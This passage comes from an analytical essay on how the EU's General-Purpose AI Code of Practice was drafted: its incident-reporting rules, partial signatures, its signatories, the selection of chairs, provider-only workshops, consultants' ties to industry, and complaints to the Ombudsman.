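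- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights

The final text also requires providers to keep their records for at least five years, up from 12 months in the second draft. The first draft included near misses in the reporting process, but the second only encouraged providers to report them. In the final text, data on near misses may form part of a report on an actual incident.

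The rules on third-party datasets and discrimination became much weaker and the security rules became more flexible, but incident reporting gained deadlines. These examples do not suggest that every draft was weaker than the last.

### One code or three?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which raised the legal question of whether a company can sign one chapter of the Code and still use it to demonstrate compliance. This is doubtful if the Code is a single document, but presents no difficulty if the three chapters are separate codes.

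Article 56(7) of the AI Act allows one kind of partial signature. A provider whose models present no systemic risk may limit itself to the duties in Article 53 by signing only the Transparency and Copyright chapters, since the third chapter does not apply to it. xAI instead signed the third chapter, which covers the most capable models, and left out the two that apply to providers generally.

The Commission accepted xAI's signature but stated that the company would have to show compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by "alternative adequate means", as a non-signatory would. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider that opts out of a chapter likewise loses the benefit of the Code only for the subjects in that chapter.

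There is also evidence for a single code. The Commission referred to one Code throughout the drafting, each chapter has the same objectives and calls itself part of "this Code of Practice", and the signature form commits a company to the Code without mentioning chapters. Article 56(7) also permits one kind of partial signature, which would arguably be unnecessary if every kind were allowed.

Peukert concludes that there are in practice three codes. The Act does not provide for signing a single chapter, but if the Commission accepts xAI's choice to sign only the Safety and Security chapter, it should also accept a company that signs only the Transparency chapter or only the Copyright chapter. He attributes part of the fragmentation to the AI Office dropping its original plan to appoint a chair to coordinate all the groups.

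This is a convincing account of how the Code works. It is less certain that the practice is lawful, and a court may never decide the question. Peukert points out that companies have no reason to challenge an arrangement that benefits them, and that no dispute arises as long as the Commission accepts their signatures.

### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the code in the summer of 2025 at the AI Office's invitation. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and the smaller European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral. xAI signed only one chapter.

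Meta was the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The large Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek also did not appear on the first list of signatories.

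## Who shaped the text: independence, access and authorship

Thirteen people drafted the Code. Critics have questioned how the AI Office chose them, why providers could reach them more easily than anyone else could, and how far the finished text was still their own.

### The choice of chairs

The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence. A month before the appointments, Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer argued in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* that the choice was of "paramount importance" because the chairs would be the "de facto pen holders". Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), and had worked on the AI Act negotiations. Kutterer headed a consultancy and advised SaferAI, an AI safety organisation.

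Zenner and Kutterer took the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation as their model. They credit Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, with borrowing the idea of a code from it, though the idea may also have come from the Franco-German-Italian non-paper. The first disinformation code, in 2018, gave many reviewers the impression that companies were promising the minimum. The Commission then brought in civil society and pressed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer concluded that the credibility of the AI code would also depend on independent chairs. They wanted chairs who knew GPAI models and had run committees at European or international level.

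They also asked for strong EU representation, but thought it would be "a win for the EU" to appoint a significant number of well-known experts from elsewhere, because many leading AI safety researchers worked outside the EU and foreign companies might accept the result more readily.

Peukert, the copyright co-chair, finds it remarkable that most of his colleagues worked for institutions outside the EU. He counts three at Stanford, one each at Oxford, Cambridge, Montréal and Ottawa, and one at a think tank based in the United States and Britain. But workplace is a crude measure of European ties. Schaake, one of the three at Stanford, had spent ten years in the European Parliament. Workplace is also a poor measure of independence from the providers, because past employers and funding matter more for that.

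MEPs also had doubts about the procedure. On 24 September 2024, six days before the opening Plenary, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that three MEPs were asking how the Commission was making the appointments. A change in the Commission's leadership may have disrupted the process. Voss also submitted a written question about the appointments, which Parltrack's *6 Written questions of Axel VOSS* lists under 5 December. By then the chairs had published their first draft.

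Peukert writes that the chairs did not always draft in a way the Commission welcomed, which suggests that their independence was real. Outsiders can do little to check this, because every chair signed a declaration not to disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. Peukert is also bound by the declaration, and he took part in the process he assesses.

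### The providers' workshops

At the end of April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor corporate lobbying, published an investigation into the drafting based on interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the AI Office invited only the model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, excluding some 350 other organisations. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees.

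Everyone else depended on the working groups and the plenaries, where the organisers filtered questions through the online tool Slido. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the top ten, although sources told the investigators that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Anyone who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, and the deadline could fall before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion.

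With hundreds of people in a call, questions had to be filtered somehow. But voting favours questions that many people share, so a small organisation's objection to one clause is unlikely to reach the top ten.

Participants also found it hard to organise. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a list of participants and did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up to find possible allies. Her organisation complained privately to Commissioner Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure".

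Sources said that the AI Office never distributed the minutes of the provider workshops, although it had promised to. Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them.

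The claim about the minutes rests on anonymous sources, but Peukert, one of the chairs, also describes live exchanges between the chairs and other participants as limited. He mentions four plenary sessions in which only a few people could speak, and adds that the chairs were free to meet anyone who asked for a separate conversation.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google objected that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model providers. Other organisations did outnumber the providers several times over, but the groups never voted, so the majority could not outvote them.

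Article 56 also favours the providers, since it gives everyone else only a supporting role. The AI Office had no duty to include civil society, and Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. Peukert defends the workshops because only providers have to fulfil the duties, only they can sign the Code, and they know the technology best. These are good reasons to consult providers at length, but they do not explain why the others had to do without the minutes or wait until the last round for a workshop.

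The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). All participants did have the same opportunity in the written surveys and the working groups, but not in the workshops, which the AI Office's own call had reserved for providers.

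### The consultants and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The investigation also examined the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders said the three handled communications, prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised participants' written comments for the drafting. Summarising is the sensitive task because it can determine which objections a drafter notices. Wavestone would not tell the investigators what its tasks were.

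All three had links to providers:

- Wavestone had helped Microsoft to introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the Code.
- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

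Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has written on conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He considered them "not illegal" but possibly problematic democratically. The investigation contains no example of the consultants slanting a summary, so it demonstrates a risk rather than actual harm.

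The two groups nevertheless announced that on 4 June 2025 they would complain to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in the EU institutions. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. The complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that it relied on the tender documents, which excluded bidders with "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance".

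It also cited a 2020 case, apparently the one described in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman criticises Commission following BlackRock contract inquiry*. The Commission had hired the investment company BlackRock for a study in a field where BlackRock had financial and regulatory interests. Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, asked for better guidelines on assessing bidders and suggested stricter conflict-of-interest rules. The precedent helps the complainants, but it led to recommendations and would not by itself invalidate a contract.

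No decision on the complaint about the Code appears to have been published. In 2026 the current Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, named three open inquiries into AI, and none of them concerned the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One of the three also began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, but it deals with the bodies that write harmonised standards for AI. The Ombudsman opened that inquiry with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* followed on 27 November 2026.

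### Did access weaken the Code?

The critics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Providers had more access to the chairs than other participants did.
2. The text moved towards what the providers had asked for.
3. Therefore the providers' access weakened the Code.

The first premise is well supported, and the second is true of some important passages. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be treated as an optional risk, and the third draft made this change. They also objected that the copyright checks on datasets would "reverse the burden of proof", and the third draft reduced those checks to reasonable efforts to obtain information. But providers did not get everything they wanted, since the rules on reporting incidents became stricter.

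It is harder to establish that the workshops were how Google and Microsoft obtained changes they wanted. The companies had submitted their papers to member states, not to the chairs. The papers therefore show what the companies wanted and that they coordinated their requests, but not how they succeeded. A company with several routes to the drafters might have obtained the same changes without any workshops.

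Pressure from the US government is one rival explanation for the cuts in the third draft, published on 11 March 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. That month, the Trump administration also threatened tariffs in response to taxes and fines on American technology companies. Both events could have influenced the third draft. The better-known letter from the US Mission to the EU, which the Commission confirmed receiving, became public only at the end of April, so it is more likely to have affected the final text than the earlier cuts.

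The Commission was also changing course for its own reasons. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes a tension between turning the Act into detailed technical rules and simplifying regulation, which had become a priority after the Act was adopted. In Paris, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". This change in priorities would explain a general softening, including on points no provider had raised. But it is not fully separate from pressure by providers, because her promise came about a week after public criticism from Meta and Google.

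A third possibility is that the Act required the changes. If discrimination does not meet the legal definition of systemic risk, the chairs had to take it off the list regardless of who asked. Several of the Act's negotiators reject this. In March 2025 seven current and former MEPs and Carme Artigas, who negotiated for the Council, wrote to Virkkunen that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported their alarm.

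The signatories' main legal argument was that the chairs had confused whether a model falls under the stricter rules with which risks its provider must then assess. A model's capabilities help to determine the first, but the signatories argued that the provider must assess all the model's systemic risks, including those that do not arise from exceptional capabilities. They asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did not reflect this. Negotiators' recollections do not bind a court, and the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. But a recital mentions discrimination among the possible risks, so the chairs had a choice under the law.

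The need for signatures is the most convincing alternative explanation. Everyone involved knew that the Code would be of little use if the main providers refused to sign it. A civil society representative told the investigators that the drafters did not want to give providers everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by signatures from large technology companies, which let providers use the threat of not signing as leverage. Meta said in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it would not sign.

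A provider can make that threat in a newspaper as easily as in a workshop. The Commission could have weakened the threat, because the Act allows it to give a code general validity or, if no adequate code is ready in time, to impose common rules. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to "underplay its hand", but it chose to seek signatures instead.

People outside the workshops also influenced the text. Brando Benifei, one of the letter's signatories, said in July that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final version, while providers had obtained "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The final text does mention fundamental rights among its broad types of risk, though Benifei, as a politician, had reasons to claim a success.

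The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the critics make. Providers influenced the Code, probably more through their power to refuse to sign it than through their seats in the workshops. The workshops would still have helped them turn that power into specific changes of wording. The minutes might show how often this happened.

### Whose text is it?

EU institutions have given different accounts of who wrote the Code. The European Commission presented the third draft as "written by independent experts", and after publication it repeated that the chairs and vice-chairs had written the Code. The Ombudsman's office has described the Code as guidelines drawn up by "stakeholders, including industry, civil society and academia".

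In August 2025 the European Commission (2025) replied to the French Senate, which had criticised the copyright rules and the way the Code was being made. It said that independent experts had written the Code and that the text reflected a compromise shaped by more than a thousand participants. It added that it had passed the Senate's opinion on to the experts and that all the member states had been closely involved, including through the AI Board's group on GPAI models.

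Peukert describes a much smaller role for the member states. The Board mostly advised or observed, possibly because it started late. National supervisory authorities had no influence, probably because none was operating yet. The chairs did consult Parliament in every round. Both accounts can be true if the Commission means that governments had opportunities to comment and Peukert means that their comments changed little. Peukert was in a position to see how much those comments changed, at least for copyright.

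Peukert assigns most of the influence to the chairs, the providers and the Commission, including its AI Office. Besides organising the process, the AI Office wrote the questions for the first consultation, worked with the chairs constantly and sometimes gave them legal advice jointly with the Commission's copyright unit. Public evidence of this involvement is rare, but the second draft, published under the chairs' names, contains an information box in which the AI Office suggested moving the list of systemic risks into its own guidelines. Peukert sees the box as a sign of differing opinions about the Code's scope and of unclear responsibility for the result.

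He knows of no other non-legislative EU instrument whose drafting was handed to independent experts in this way. Under EU data protection law, for example, companies or their associations usually write codes of conduct. They may hire consultants, but they remain responsible for the outcome. For the AI code, one group wrote the text, another signed it and a third approved it, with no vote and nobody in control of all three steps.

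Peukert also infers that the text of 10 July already reflected the "red lines" of all the main actors, because the signatures and the approval followed within three weeks. This is a reasonable inference for the Commission and the companies that signed, but it does not hold for Meta, which refused to sign, or for xAI, which accepted only one chapter.

Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati make a more specific allegation. On 30 June 2025, ten days before the Code's publication, they wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies "exclusive access to the latest version of the text", along with bilateral meetings. Nemitz was a Commission director until he retired that year, and Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a think tank. They are well-informed critics, but their article is an opinion piece and cites no document or named source for the claim.

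If this is correct, it is more serious than anything about the workshops. Other participants last commented at the end of March, on the third draft, and did not see the text again until it was final. A company that read a version in between could have objected to wording that nobody else knew about. Peukert's remark about red lines is compatible with this but does not confirm it, because the chairs could have learned the companies' positions in meetings without showing them a text.

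Divided authorship has complicated at least one attempt to correct the Code. The AI Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption, but the Code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP who had also signed the March 2025 letter, asked the Commission to correct this. The Commission replied that it could not amend the Code, only decide whether it was adequate as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

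Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). Anjinho opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She closed the case on 8 October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).
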